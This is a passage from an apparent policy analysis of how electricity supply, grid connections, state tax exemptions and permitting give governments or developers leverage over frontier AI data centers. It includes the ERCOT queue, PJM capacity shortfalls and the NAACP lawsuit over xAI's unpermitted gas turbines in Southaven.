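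Transmission lines are slow to build partly because the utilities that build them are under less time pressure than the developers that need them. CRA puts a utility's return on equity at around 10 percent, a fraction of what large technology companies earn, and notes that utilities make money by building things but have much less reason to build them fast. A month's delay that costs the developer $650 million may cost the utility very little. The developer can offer to pay for the line, but the utility still has to get the route approved and acquire the land.

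Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* calls the availability of electricity the main bottleneck for AI's growth, and attributes this to the difficulty of connecting new data centers rather than a general shortage of energy. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. AI boom is completely upending the electricity market* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has also called power the main limit on new data center capacity. Jassy is not a neutral source, because he would benefit from faster approvals, but Amazon has as much money to spend on the problem as almost anyone.

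Money can buy substitutes for grid power. Latitude Media's *The great electron race* says that developers often choose gas generators and fuel cells for on-site power mainly because they are available now. It also describes plans for a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, with up to 1.4 GW of gas generators and no grid connection.

Even an off-grid campus needs an air permit, though, and a developer can't lawfully buy one from an official. Paying for good lawyers, good engineers and a cleaner design helps, but if an agency needs a year to decide, even a company as rich as Google has to wait a year. A governor or a legislature can tell the agency to hurry, and a developer with servers on order may want that more than any subsidy.

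## The view that governments depend on developers more than developers depend on them

A governor who tells an agency to hurry usually wants something from the developer, such as jobs, tax revenue or a campus that would otherwise go to a neighboring state. Some political scientists would expect the governor to need the developer more than the developer needs the governor. Officials who want investment cannot make anyone build a data center, so they supply the power, cut taxes and relax rules. They rarely dare to use their legal right to refuse a project.

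### Why officials try to please investors

The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the best-known account of this dependence in *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, private companies decide where to build and how many people to employ. Voters tend to punish governments for unemployment and slow growth, so officials need companies to invest. A government can forbid an investment, but it cannot order a company to build a factory that would lose money. It therefore has to offer inducements, and Lindblom called this the privileged position of business. A 1978 review of the book in the New York Review of Books listed subsidies, tariffs and tax rebates among the inducements.

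The approvals an AI data center needs give governments only the power to forbid it. That power is much less useful to a government that has promised voters a technology boom than to one that would be content without the data center.

Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, distinguish this structural power from instrumental power, which companies get by lobbying and giving money to campaigns. Even without lobbying, a legislator who expects developers to leave may never introduce a bill requiring outside tests of AI models, so there is no record of a demand or a refusal. That makes the theory hard to test, because the record would look the same if the legislator had never thought about AI models.

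A company's structural power depends on how easily officials think it could go elsewhere. Hacker and Pierson expect this power to be weaker for companies with immobile assets and stronger in federal countries, because moving to another state is much easier than moving abroad. They argue that before the Great Depression, state leaders kept social reforms modest for fear that employers would leave. When policymaking shifted to Washington in the 1930s, employers lost much of that advantage and had to rely on lobbying, and Congress passed the Social Security Act.

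Even a developer with a half-built campus keeps some structural power while it is still choosing among states for its next one.

Lindblom's critics pointed out that governments often adopt policies that most businesses oppose. Lindblom partly agreed. *The Structural Power of Business* (Marsh, Akram and Birkett, 2016) explains that he thought governments also had things business needed, including legitimacy and control over policy, and that the two sides negotiated. The terms they reach are therefore better evidence of who needs whom than the theory is.

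### What states have given up

Texas, like most states, exempts data center equipment from sales tax. The Texas exemption began in 2013. A data center qualifies if it has at least 100,000 square feet, $200 million of investment over five years and 20 jobs that pay more than the local average, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Lawmakers File to Repeal the Data Center Sales Tax Exemption*. For up to 15 years, its owner then pays no state sales tax (normally 6.25 percent) on electricity, software or equipment such as servers, generators and cooling systems. The period is 20 years for a project with $500 million of investment and 40 jobs.

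The exemption saves the owner of a one-gigawatt site about $1.6 billion on servers and networks, or $41 million for each of the 40 jobs the law requires. A campus that big would probably employ many more people, but even with 1,000 employees the figure would be $1.6 million per job. The exemption also saves the owner $37 million a year on an electricity bill of $590 million. Utilities can offer discounts too in contracts with large customers, but they often keep those contracts confidential, which makes the discounts hard to compare.

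The exemptions have cost far more than officials expected. Good Jobs First, a watchdog group that wants states to stop granting them, collected states' own figures in July 2026, and AutoInformed published the findings. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DATA SURGE* (2026) gives the earlier forecast for Texas, and Bloomberg Government compares Virginia's losses with the first projections.

| State | Earlier figure | Later figure |
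|---|---|---|
| Texas | $130 million (2023 forecast for 2025) | Over $1 billion (2025) |
| Virginia | About $100 million a year (first projections) | $1.6 billion (fiscal 2025) |
| Georgia | About $330 million (old forecast for fiscal 2026) | $2.5 billion (new forecast for fiscal 2026) |
| Ohio | $555 million (2024) | $1.6 billion (2025) |

The errors arise partly because most of these exemptions have no overall limit. A state can estimate the price of an offer for one campus, but if it exempts every data center above a certain size, the revenue it loses depends on how many companies decide to build. States Newsroom's *Many states don't report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026) reports that 14 states do not disclose how much revenue they lose.

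These figures probably overstate the lost revenue because they count the tax on all exempt equipment, including equipment that companies would have installed in another state if they had to pay. If a third of the campuses would have gone elsewhere, the state lost two-thirds of the reported sum. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, argues that exempting business equipment is ordinary sales tax policy rather than a subsidy. But officials who fear losing the investment will hesitate to end the exemption whether or not it counts as a subsidy. Consistent with Lindblom's argument, Georgia's governor, Brian Kemp, vetoed a suspension of his state's exemption in 2024 because it could undermine investment, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported.

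States also compete for particular campuses, often in private. Suppose a campus would be worth $2 billion to one state and $1.5 billion to another. The first state can win by offering just over $1.5 billion and keep just under $500 million of the benefit. If both states valued the campus at $2 billion, they could bid until the winner kept almost nothing. A state that misjudged its costs as badly as Texas did could end up worse off by winning.

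Each month that a finished one-gigawatt site stands idle costs $650 million, so a connection two and a half months sooner is worth as much as Texas's exemption on the first set of servers. A state that is short of money can therefore compete for developers by speeding up its permits, which costs the treasury very little. But a state known for fast approvals will find it hard to use delay as a threat.

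One company can also receive most of the benefit from a state's exemption. Amazon received more than 83 percent of the benefit from Indiana's in 2025, according to Good Jobs First. Indiana would have difficulty replacing that much investment if Amazon stopped building there, but Amazon could not easily replace the gigawatt of capacity at New Carlisle either.

### The fear of losing to China

The federal government has less reason than the states to care whether a campus goes to Ohio or Indiana. It wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones, and President Trump has cited that goal as a reason to supply them with power. In November 2026 he urged the Senate to pass BAAJA, a bill that would speed up approvals for power plants and transmission lines. He wrote that "China will take any Data Center that we don't want," according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

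Taken literally, this warning is unlikely to come true. If an American developer lost a site in Ohio, export controls would keep it from simply installing its chips in China, and it would more likely build the campus in another state. A weaker version of the warning is more plausible. If refusals across the country reduced the total computing capacity that American developers could build, China would find it easier to catch up. That would take many refusals or a national limit, rather than one county's decision.

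The argument affects policy even if the danger is exaggerated. The bank ING considers sweeping federal limits on data center construction unlikely while Trump is in office, partly because his administration sees data centers as essential to competing with China. A government that believes this cannot easily threaten all its developers at once, but it can still threaten one, since a lead over China does not depend on any particular company. The Pentagon could break with Anthropic partly because other American companies also make frontier models.

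On 20 November, Trump went further and said he would not let American companies build data centers abroad. He threatened a "tremendous tax" on any that did, as Republic World's *'China Will Take All Of Them'* reported. The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026) notes that he had not discussed the idea with his cabinet and that only Congress can impose taxes. If Congress imposed one, developers would lose much of their ability to bargain with the United States by threatening to build in countries like the United Arab Emirates. The tax would strengthen Washington much more than Ohio, because developers could still choose among the states.

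At the same press conference, Trump told communities to bargain hard with the companies. "They have plenty of money. Take it," he said. The advice makes sense for a town with something scarce to sell, but it is hard to reconcile with the warning that China will take whatever Americans turn down.

### Support without direction

A government might give a developer cheap power because it needs the investment, or because it wants to direct what the developer does. The two motives can be hard to tell apart until the developer does something the government dislikes. A government that wants to direct companies sets conditions, checks that companies meet them and withdraws its support if they don't. South Korea did this in the 1960s and 1970s, when it gave exporters cheap loans and could cut off companies that missed their targets.

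American tax exemptions look much more like support from governments that need investment. The conditions in Texas concern floor space, spending and jobs, and the state has been slow to enforce even those. By July 2026 it had certified 138 data centers and audited 20, six of which did not meet the requirements. Long commitments also make it harder for a government to start directing a company later. Amazon, Meta and Google have tax exemptions that cover any facility they build in Ohio until at least 2055, 2056 and 2058 respectively, according to WVXU's *Data center action one question facing Ohio lawmakers during lame duck* (2026). Unless Ohio can lawfully revoke those exemptions, it cannot threaten to withdraw them in 2035 over how Google tests a model.

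Support of this kind can still change how developers compete. Suppose two rivals each plan a one-gigawatt site for $38 billion, and the state hosting one of them waives $1.6 billion in tax. That developer can afford about 4 percent more construction. Its rival asks its own host state for the same waiver and gets it. Both developers then have more computing than they could have bought alone, but neither has gained on the other. The two states have given up $3.2 billion without acquiring any say over the models.

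Public budgets, jobs and perhaps a governor's reputation then depend on the developers' success, so officials have more reason to help them again and less reason to slow them down. A developer that wants to avoid a safety rule can tell its state government that the rule would send its next data center elsewhere, and tell the federal government that the rule would help China. Competition between companies can thus become competition between governments, while the companies still decide how to train and release their models.

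Congress could stop the states from bidding against each other, much as the New Deal limited employers' ability to play states off against one another on social policy. Nobody has comparable authority over both the United States and China, so bidding between them would be harder to stop.

### When voters notice

Culpepper (2012), in *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, summarizes years of research by saying that "business power goes down as political salience goes up," meaning that companies have less influence when the public cares more about an issue. People normally care very little about a sales tax exemption for servers, but they care a lot about a rising electricity bill.

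Political support for Wisconsin's data center tax exemption weakened over about three years. In June 2023, the legislature's budget committee included the exemption in a six-page motion as item 12 of 14. An official summary listed its cost as "unknown." Isthmus' *How Wisconsin's data center tax break came to be* reports that 15 organizations, including Microsoft and several utilities, had hired 59 lobbyists to push for the exemption. By October 2026, both main candidates for governor wanted to end it. One of them, David Crowley, had hoped less than a year earlier that Wisconsin would become a global data center hub.

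The companies' use of 59 lobbyists is weak evidence against the theory of structural power. If legislators had been afraid enough of losing the investment, the companies would not have needed so many lobbyists to persuade them. The government's apparent dependence on the companies may have been partly the result of good lobbying on a subject nobody else was following, and voters can undo that kind of influence more easily than structural power.

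Other states have turned against the exemptions. In March 2026, Moore counted more than a dozen that were curtailing or rewriting them (*Backlash Spurs Review of Data Center Tax Breaks*, 2026). Pennsylvania's House voted in June, with support from both parties, to revoke the state's exemption (Williamsport Sun-Gazette, *State House votes to revoke tax break for data center industry*, 2026). Arizona froze its exemption through 2029 (Priest, *Data centers dominated 2026 session*, 2026). In Texas, 23 of the 31 senators and senators-elect had signed a repeal bill within a week of the November elections. The bill's author, Republican Joan Huffman, argued that a project that makes sense in Texas "should make sense without a multi-billion-dollar subsidy" (FOX 26 Houston, *Texas State Senator Joan Huffman files legislation to repeal data center sales*).

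These reversals will test how much the states needed to offer. If developers keep building in Arizona without the exemption, officials there overestimated the risk of losing them. If construction moves to states that still have one, the officials were right to worry, and other legislatures will probably notice. The result probably won't be clear soon, because projects started under the old terms will continue for some time.

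Public anger weakens some companies more than others. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, discusses Hungary, where Viktor Orbán's government imposed punishing taxes on foreign banks after the financial crisis but kept its bargains with German carmakers, whose factories were central to its plans for growth. AI developers could be in both positions at once, since residents with higher electricity bills may resent them while the White House treats them as central to growth.

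Virginia responded to both pressures with a compromise. In June 2026 it approved the first statewide tax tied to data centers' electricity use but kept their sales tax exemption, according to *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive* (Taylor, 2026). In Ohio, Governor Mike DeWine froze the state's exemption for new construction, but Amazon, Meta and Google appear to keep theirs under existing contracts. The freeze may therefore hurt a newcomer like xAI more than the companies that already benefit most. The Ohio legislature did not pass a broader bill that would have created a separate electricity rate for data centers, capped local tax breaks at 50 percent and regulated data centers' water use. None of those measures would have changed how a developer trains or tests its models.

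## How scarce electricity is for frontier AI

How much Ohio or any other state could ask of a developer depends on how scarce electricity is. Power is hard to get in some places, but the most alarming figures come from counting requests for electricity, many of which will never turn into data centers.

### A small share of the world's electricity

Data centers of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That is an average draw of about 55 GW. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) puts their share at around 1.5 percent of the world's electricity. The IEA expects the total to reach 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or about 3 percent.

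Ritchie estimates in *How much electricity does AI consume?* that AI used about 0.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2025, and that other data centers used more than twice as much as those built for AI. But consumption at AI-focused data centers rose 50 percent in 2025, compared with 17 percent for all data centers, and the IEA projects it will triple by 2030.

Half a percent of the world's electricity is too little to cause a general shortage, but developers want so much of it in one place that supplying them is difficult. xAI's first cluster in Memphis, with a capacity of about 150 MW, accounted for 5 percent of the local utility's peak demand, and Colossus 2 is about six times as big. For comparison, the first phase of the chip factory that TSMC is building in Arizona will draw 200 MW, according to Works in Progress.

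New Carlisle, the largest site now operating, has an estimated 1,037 MW of computing equipment, and the biggest sites under construction are about twice that size. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects that Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin will reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028, and that New Carlisle will grow to 1,925 MW. These figures are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements, and about 80 percent of them fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. New Carlisle's present capacity could easily be 800 or 1,400 MW, so it may not be larger than Colossus 2.

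If the record power capacity for a single site kept doubling every ten months, it would reach about 3.6 GW by May 2028, well above the figure for Fairwater. Developers may therefore be starting to slow down, for lack of power or some other reason. It is too early to be sure, because Epoch AI lists only projects under construction. The largest sites have taken less than two years to build, so a developer that breaks ground early in 2027 could still surpass Fairwater.

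### Training a model and serving its users

Power demand is forecast to grow much faster for single training runs than for data centers as a whole. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which the electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, prepared with Epoch AI, put the peak demand of the largest runs at 100 to 150 MW in August 2025. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 22 MW. The paper projects that one run will need 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030.

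The projection starts from the amount of computing in the largest training runs, which has grown about 4.2 times a year since 2018. Two things keep power from growing as fast. Chips do more computing with the same energy each year, by an assumed 33 to 52 percent, and training runs get longer, by an assumed 10 to 20 percent, which spreads the work over more days. Dividing the growth in computing by the other two gives the growth in power:

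4.2 ÷ (1.33 × 1.10) ≈ 2.9 times a year

4.2 ÷ (1.52 × 1.20) ≈ 2.3 times a year

EPRI also allowed for uncertainty in the growth of computing, which widened the range to 2.2 to 2.9. Most of that range is above the historical rate of 2.2 because training runs can't keep getting longer at the old pace. A run of more than about 15 months would do worse than one that started later with better chips and finished on the same day.

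The model sets no limit on how much power utilities can supply, so it estimates what developers would want if past trends continued and is a poor guide to what they will get. The forecast for 2028 looks achievable, since Fairwater could hold a run of 1 to 2 GW. The upper end of the 2030 forecast, 16 GW, is much harder to believe. In the IEA's projection, as Ritchie describes it, AI-focused data centers will use an average of 54 GW worldwide in 2030, about half of all data-center electricity. A single 16 GW run would use almost a third of that 54 GW while it lasted, and several developers would presumably want one. EPRI itself considers the higher growth rates less likely.

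A developer could also split a training run across several sites. Google has trained its Gemini models across data centers in separate metropolitan areas. In October 2025, Epoch AI outlined a 10 GW training run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, though it expected developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

Developers also need electricity for inference, which means running finished models for users. EPRI wrote that OpenAI and Google had reported using similar amounts of power for training and inference. Inference may now use more. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity of the world's chips to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. Both numbers are rough, and the demand figure relies on proxies such as the number of tokens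 Google processes. But if demand is growing anywhere near that fast, a developer can sell almost all the inference it has the power to run.

Inference is easier to spread across sites than training. Users' requests don't depend on one another, so a developer can answer requests from many medium-sized sites, while a large training run works best on one big campus. A government that refuses a gigawatt site therefore seems to threaten training more than inference.

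A developer can usually move work between its sites, which weakens a state's threat to block a new one. OpenAI had 1.9 GW of capacity in 2025, and its internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts, according to Epoch AI. A training run of 1 to 2 GW would use at most a fifth of the forecast capacity. If a state refused OpenAI a new campus, OpenAI could train the model at a large site it already had and either serve fewer users for a few months or rent other capacity for them. Plenty of capacity is available to rent, though it is expensive. AI data centers worldwide had about 30 GW at the end of 2025, of which OpenAI had around 6 percent. A developer of that size would lose revenue and time if it lost one site, but it could probably still train its next model.

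### The queue in Texas

In August 2026, companies were asking to connect more than 1,800 projects to ERCOT's grid, about 90 percent of them data centers. The requests totaled more than 474 GW, according to National Law Review. Texas's record electricity demand is a little over 90 GW.

These requests, which total 474 GW in one state, cannot all be serious. That is about sixteen times the capacity of all the world's AI data centers at the end of 2025. If nine-tenths of the power went to AI sites, and those sites used a third of it for cooling and other overhead, building them at $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment would cost more than $10 trillion. America's biggest technology companies would need about sixteen years to spend that much at their 2026 rate.

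Requests for grid connections exceed actual demand for several reasons. A company that wants a single one-gigawatt campus may apply in four places and build wherever it gets the earliest date, adding four gigawatts to the queues for one gigawatt of demand. An unnecessary application costs little compared with a month's delay to a finished site. Some applicants have land but no chips and no customer, and hope to sell the site once it has a connection. Developers with real projects also add to the excess, since operators often start with an oversized grid connection and fill their buildings with servers gradually, according to IEA analysts. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the Texas commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here."

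In September, ERCOT provisionally sorted the candidate projects for Batch Zero, its first group study, into tiers. It calls the top tier "base load" and the second "studied load."

| ERCOT's provisional decision | Projects | Power requested | Average per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top tier | 204 | 66.4 GW | 325 MW |
| Second tier | 158 | 127.9 GW | 809 MW |
| Excluded from Batch Zero | 373 | 302.2 GW | 810 MW |

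The rows add up to 496.5 GW, more than the whole queue in August, so they are not a breakdown of the earlier total. KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* puts the two accepted tiers at 191.8 GW instead of 194.3 GW. Some applicants were disputing their places, and Chad Seely, a senior vice president at ERCOT, warned that "these numbers will change."

ERCOT left out about 60 percent of the power in this group, and the projects in its top tier average less than half the size of the others. Even so, the top tier's 66.4 GW would add nearly three-quarters to the state's record peak, and it exceeds the roughly 50 GW that EPRI thought all AI data centers in the United States might need by 2030. Either that forecast was much too low, or a large part of the top tier's demand will come from other kinds of users, come after 2030 or never come.

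A place in either tier does not guarantee any electricity. Under an audit that Governor Greg Abbott ordered in August, ERCOT has to check that the projects are ready to build before it can start the Batch Zero study. This includes asking for a deed or lease and for permits.

Exaggerated requests can still delay real projects. If engineers model a gigawatt campus that nobody will build, they may find that the grid needs a new line, and a real campus nearby may then have to wait for the line or help pay for it. ERCOT can therefore delay a developer even where the wires and power plants would be adequate for every project that will actually be built. Its decisions about which projects to take seriously matter a great deal to developers, though it bases them on evidence about land and permits.

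### Power plants, equipment and connection dates

The clearest sign of a shortage of power plants comes from PJM, the grid operator for the mid-Atlantic states and part of the Midwest. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plant owners to commit to having their plants available in a future year. Before each auction, it sets a reliability requirement, which is the capacity it needs to keep blackouts very rare. The auction for the year beginning in June 2027 fell about 6,600 MW short of this requirement, as much power as five or six data center campuses the size of the one in Abilene would draw at full load.

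PJM's requirement includes a reserve for extreme weather and for plants that break down, so the shortfall means a thinner reserve and a higher risk of blackouts in the worst hours. It does not mean that PJM will run out of electricity on an ordinary day. The shortfall also depends on a forecast of demand, so the real gap will be smaller if the forecast counts data centers that never open.

Grids have to be big enough for a few very hot or very cold hours each year, so much of their capacity sits unused the rest of the time. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, describes a Duke University estimate that the United States could supply 76 GW of new demand without building any power plants if the new users cut their consumption by 0.25 percent over the year, equivalent to switching off completely for about 22 hours. A 0.5 percent cut would raise the figure to 98 GW. Leaving a finished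 one-gigawatt site idle for 22 hours would waste about $20 million of capital, roughly the same loss as connecting it one day late. A developer should therefore nearly always choose interruptible service now over firm service in a year.

But electricity can be scarce locally even when the national total is sufficient. A campus in Virginia cannot use a spare power plant in Oregon, and the nearest substation may be full even when the region has spare generating capacity. The grid operator also has to check how the site's power demand fluctuates. The load of an AI data center's servers can swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second, according to the IEA, and a grid needs batteries or other equipment to absorb changes that fast.

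Some of the equipment is scarce too. Every power plant and large data center needs transformers, which raise or lower voltage. *The Great Power Up*, a briefing by the law firm Foley & Lardner, reports that the wait for large transformers has grown from months to years, and that gas turbines and reciprocating engines (big piston engines that drive generators) are even harder to get. Orders for gas turbines rose 70 percent in 2025. Manufacturers can add factories, but they will want to be confident that demand will last, and queues like the one in Texas don't help them judge that.

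The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) plots the delays for turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines on a scale that runs to six years. Developers can shorten the wait by reserving equipment early or buying a site that already has a connection. Latecomers have fewer options and are more likely to need a favor from a government.

The same chart includes two bottlenecks unrelated to electricity: memory, and the advanced packaging that joins memory and processors into a finished chip. The IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to last at least until the end of 2027. Until the shortage ends, a developer may not have the chips to use an extra gigawatt that a state offers.

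### Whether power is the limit

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity supply "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. Amazon's Andy Jassy has said much the same about new data centers. In August, Fortune (2025) reported a Goldman Sachs warning that the grid could choke the industry's growth. The article contrasted this with China, where Rui Ma, who runs a media company that covers Chinese technology, toured AI hubs and found that people treated energy supply as a "solved problem." Her account is only an impression, but it suggests that the American shortage comes more from slow construction and grid connection than from any physical limit.

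Economists call a constraint binding if relaxing it slightly would produce more of what people want. By that test, power is binding for a company with chips in a warehouse and no powered building to put them in, but not for one with a powered building and no chips. Both kinds of company can exist at once, so a single answer for the whole industry may be misleading. Several frontier developers told Albergotti (2026, *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*) that they feared they had not secured enough energy, chips or data center leases. More energy alone would not help a company short of all three.

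The opposing view is that scarce power makes AI more expensive and slower to build but will not stop its growth. Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. But in a 2024 study of whether AI could keep growing until 2030, Epoch AI expected power to limit growth first, ahead of chip manufacturing, and when it launched its data center database in late 2025, it called power "a key constraint." These statements are compatible because the first constraint a developer runs into may still be one it can pay to get around, particularly when electricity is such a small part of its costs.

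AI computing capacity has kept growing so far. Satellite tracking by the IEA shows that the capacity of data centers designed for AI more than tripled in 18 months. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Chips lose value quickly, so it would make little sense for companies to keep buying more without the power to run them. These figures are decent evidence that power has not stopped the industry, but weaker evidence about the next two years, since companies order chips well before they install them and may be counting on power connections that will come late.

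The IEA's projections fall between the two views. Companies have announced far more investment since its 2025 report, but the IEA has left its central forecast for 2030 almost unchanged because it expects bottlenecks in energy and chips to hold them back. Consumption still doubles in that forecast. If the forecast is right, shortages are keeping the industry from growing even faster. The IEA thinks growth after 2030 could be higher than it now expects if manufacturers and utilities catch up.

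Even if a developer's power is only delayed, an official who can speed up its grid connection has some influence over it. But the developer will compare the official's offer with the price of buying a site that is already connected. The more such sites there are, the less it will concede.

The most useful missing figure is the number of chips that companies have received but cannot run for lack of power. Public data are too incomplete to estimate it reliably. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates the power used by the chips sold, and the institute separately tracks the capacity of operating sites. However, the site database covered only about 44 percent of the world's AI computing in September 2026, according to Epoch AI, so most of the difference between the two figures would be chips in buildings Epoch AI had not found. Some of the rest would be chips in transit or waiting for installation.

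Developers could settle much of the argument by publishing when each building's servers arrived and when its power came on. Electricity would be the limit if servers typically arrived months before the power, and chips would be the limit if the power came first. Prices offer a rougher test that does not need developers' cooperation. If power is scarce, a building with a live connection should sell for far more than an identical one without it, and the premium should shrink as utilities catch up. The memory shortage may provide a third test. If it ends in 2028 and developers still cannot build any faster, electricity will be the most likely explanation.

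## Whether developers can do without the public grid

A developer that cannot find a site with a live grid connection can try to generate its own electricity, divide a training run among several smaller sites, or build in another country. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, proposes to put data centers in orbit. All of these plans still need an official's consent, though often from a different one, and sometimes the developer chooses which official that is.

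### Gas turbines and engines

Behind-the-meter generation comes from a power plant on the customer's own side of the grid connection. At AI data centers, the plant nearly always burns natural gas in a turbine or a large piston engine. *Bypassing the Grid*, a February 2026 analysis by the energy-project tracker Cleanview, reports that a grid connection can take as long as seven years and that turbine makers quote waits as long as five to seven years. Developers have therefore turned to machines that utilities rarely buy, such as generators on truck trailers, turbines designed for aircraft and warships, and refurbished industrial turbines. One developer ordered $1.25 billion of equipment from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power generator.

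Generating power on site can be much faster than waiting for a grid connection. A utility in Virginia told Vantage Data Centers that it could not connect its site for many years, so Vantage brought in eight gas turbines and has run the site on them since September 2025. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*, published in June 2026, counted four American data centers that had built plants like this in the previous 18 months, with a total capacity of 2 GW, of which xAI had 1.5 GW. In October, Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* reported that operating capacity had nearly doubled since June, which would put it close to 4 GW.

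The 100 GW in that title may be inflated, like the queue in Texas. Fermi America's website describes its huge Project Matador as under construction, but Cleanview saw no noticeable work in satellite images for months, because Fermi had no tenant and could not raise the money. In June, Cleanview expected 5 GW to be finished by the end of 2027 if many projects ran late, and 13 GW if every project with a signed tenant finished on time. In *US Grid Constraints*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) are more confident. They expect on-site plants to power well over half of new American data centers from 2028, because the makers of engines and fuel cells have made up for the shortage of large turbines more easily than many people feared.

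Cleanview says that on-site power costs far more than grid power but gives no figure. Even if it cost twice as much, the extra cost over a year would be less than the loss from leaving a finished site idle for a month. A site with no grid connection also can't draw on the grid when a turbine breaks down, so its builder has to pay for spare machines.

A gas plant built to power a data center needs an air permit and a pipeline, and a state can often refuse either. New Mexico blocked a pipeline that would have fueled a 2.45 GW plant for one of OpenAI's Stargate sites, and Cleanview expects the site to miss its 2027 opening. In New Jersey, the cloud company Nebius has struggled to get an air permit for a 400 MW plant. Nebius has a $17.4 billion contract to supply Microsoft with computing in nine stages, seven of which depend on the plant.

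Other states have been more willing to grant permits. A 7.5 GW plant in Texas that will power Amazon data centers got its air permits in January 2026, according to AFP's *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* (2026). Texas has more than 40 GW of the announced capacity, and most of the rest is also in Republican-leaning states. Even there, a permit does not always end the dispute. *Nonprofits Seek To Halt Texas Data Center Support Projects* (Monterose, 2026) reports that two campaign groups asked a federal court in November to pause construction of power plants and backup generators for two Texas campuses.

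### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI started using truck-mounted turbines in 2024 at Colossus 1, its first data center in Memphis. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the civil rights organization NAACP, said xAI had installed at least 35 turbines without air permits, and that they could emit over 2,000 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year. xAI's side claimed that half of them were leaving, but a flight over the site on 15 June 2025 found 26 still there, including three new ones, according to BOOM's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sued For Operating Gas Turbines Without Permits*. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* reports that xAI later removed 20 turbines and got permits for the other 15.

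xAI put the Colossus 2 data center in Memphis and its power plant about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi, which placed the turbines under a different state's air regulator. In July 2025 the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality told xAI that it needed no permit, because each turbine would stay on a trailer and run for less than a year. According to the NAACP's complaint, xAI installed the turbines between August and December, and by April 2026 at least 27 were on site, with at least 495 MW of combined capacity. By the complaint's estimate, they could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, 17 times the 100-ton threshold for the Clean Air Act's stricter permitting requirements.

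The dispute is over whether a turbine on a trailer is a mobile source of pollution, like a truck, or a stationary one, like a power station. A stationary source of this size needs a permit before construction. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said in January 2026 that such turbines need permits. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that represents the NAACP, says a drone with a thermal camera filmed the Southaven turbines running nearly two weeks later.

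On 10 March 2026, Mississippi approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines and 1.2 GW of capacity, despite what the NAACP (2026) called "public disapproval." But xAI was still running the temporary turbines without a permit, and the NAACP sued on 14 April. In May it asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the unpermitted turbines while the case continued. Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution* says xAI had meanwhile installed six more turbines. The number of turbines eventually reached 69.

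The Justice Department joined the case in June on xAI's side. It called the data center "a matter of paramount national security," and a Pentagon official said the military used a version of xAI's model, Grok, for targeting and intelligence. The department argued that the federal government could end the NAACP's suit on its own authority, but on 19 October Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss it. She wrote that Congress meant to let people sue even when governments "may, for whatever reason, decline to enforce the Clean Air Act," according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit* reported that she also found the national security argument irrelevant to the case.

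On 30 October Brown rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss. She held that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's federally approved air-quality plan, and that the state regulator's view did not bind the court. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* reports that she had not yet ruled on the injunction. She also has not decided what xAI must pay or do. On 30 November the federal government asked for permission to appeal her refusal to end the case (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*).

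Meanwhile, xAI has reached its own arrangement with Mississippi. The company agreed in July to remove all 69 temporary turbines within a year, and said by the end of August that it had shut down 11 (Bennett, 2026, *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility*). The state let some of the others run five months past their 12-month limit because the permanent turbines were late. In November, the state's permit board upheld the permit for the 41 permanent turbines (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*).

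By 1 December Colossus 2 had a grid connection too, supplied by the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority (Skidmore 2026, *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*). Elon Musk said the connection would supply almost a gigawatt, but the utility did not confirm that. On-site gas had let xAI run the data center since January, before the grid was ready.

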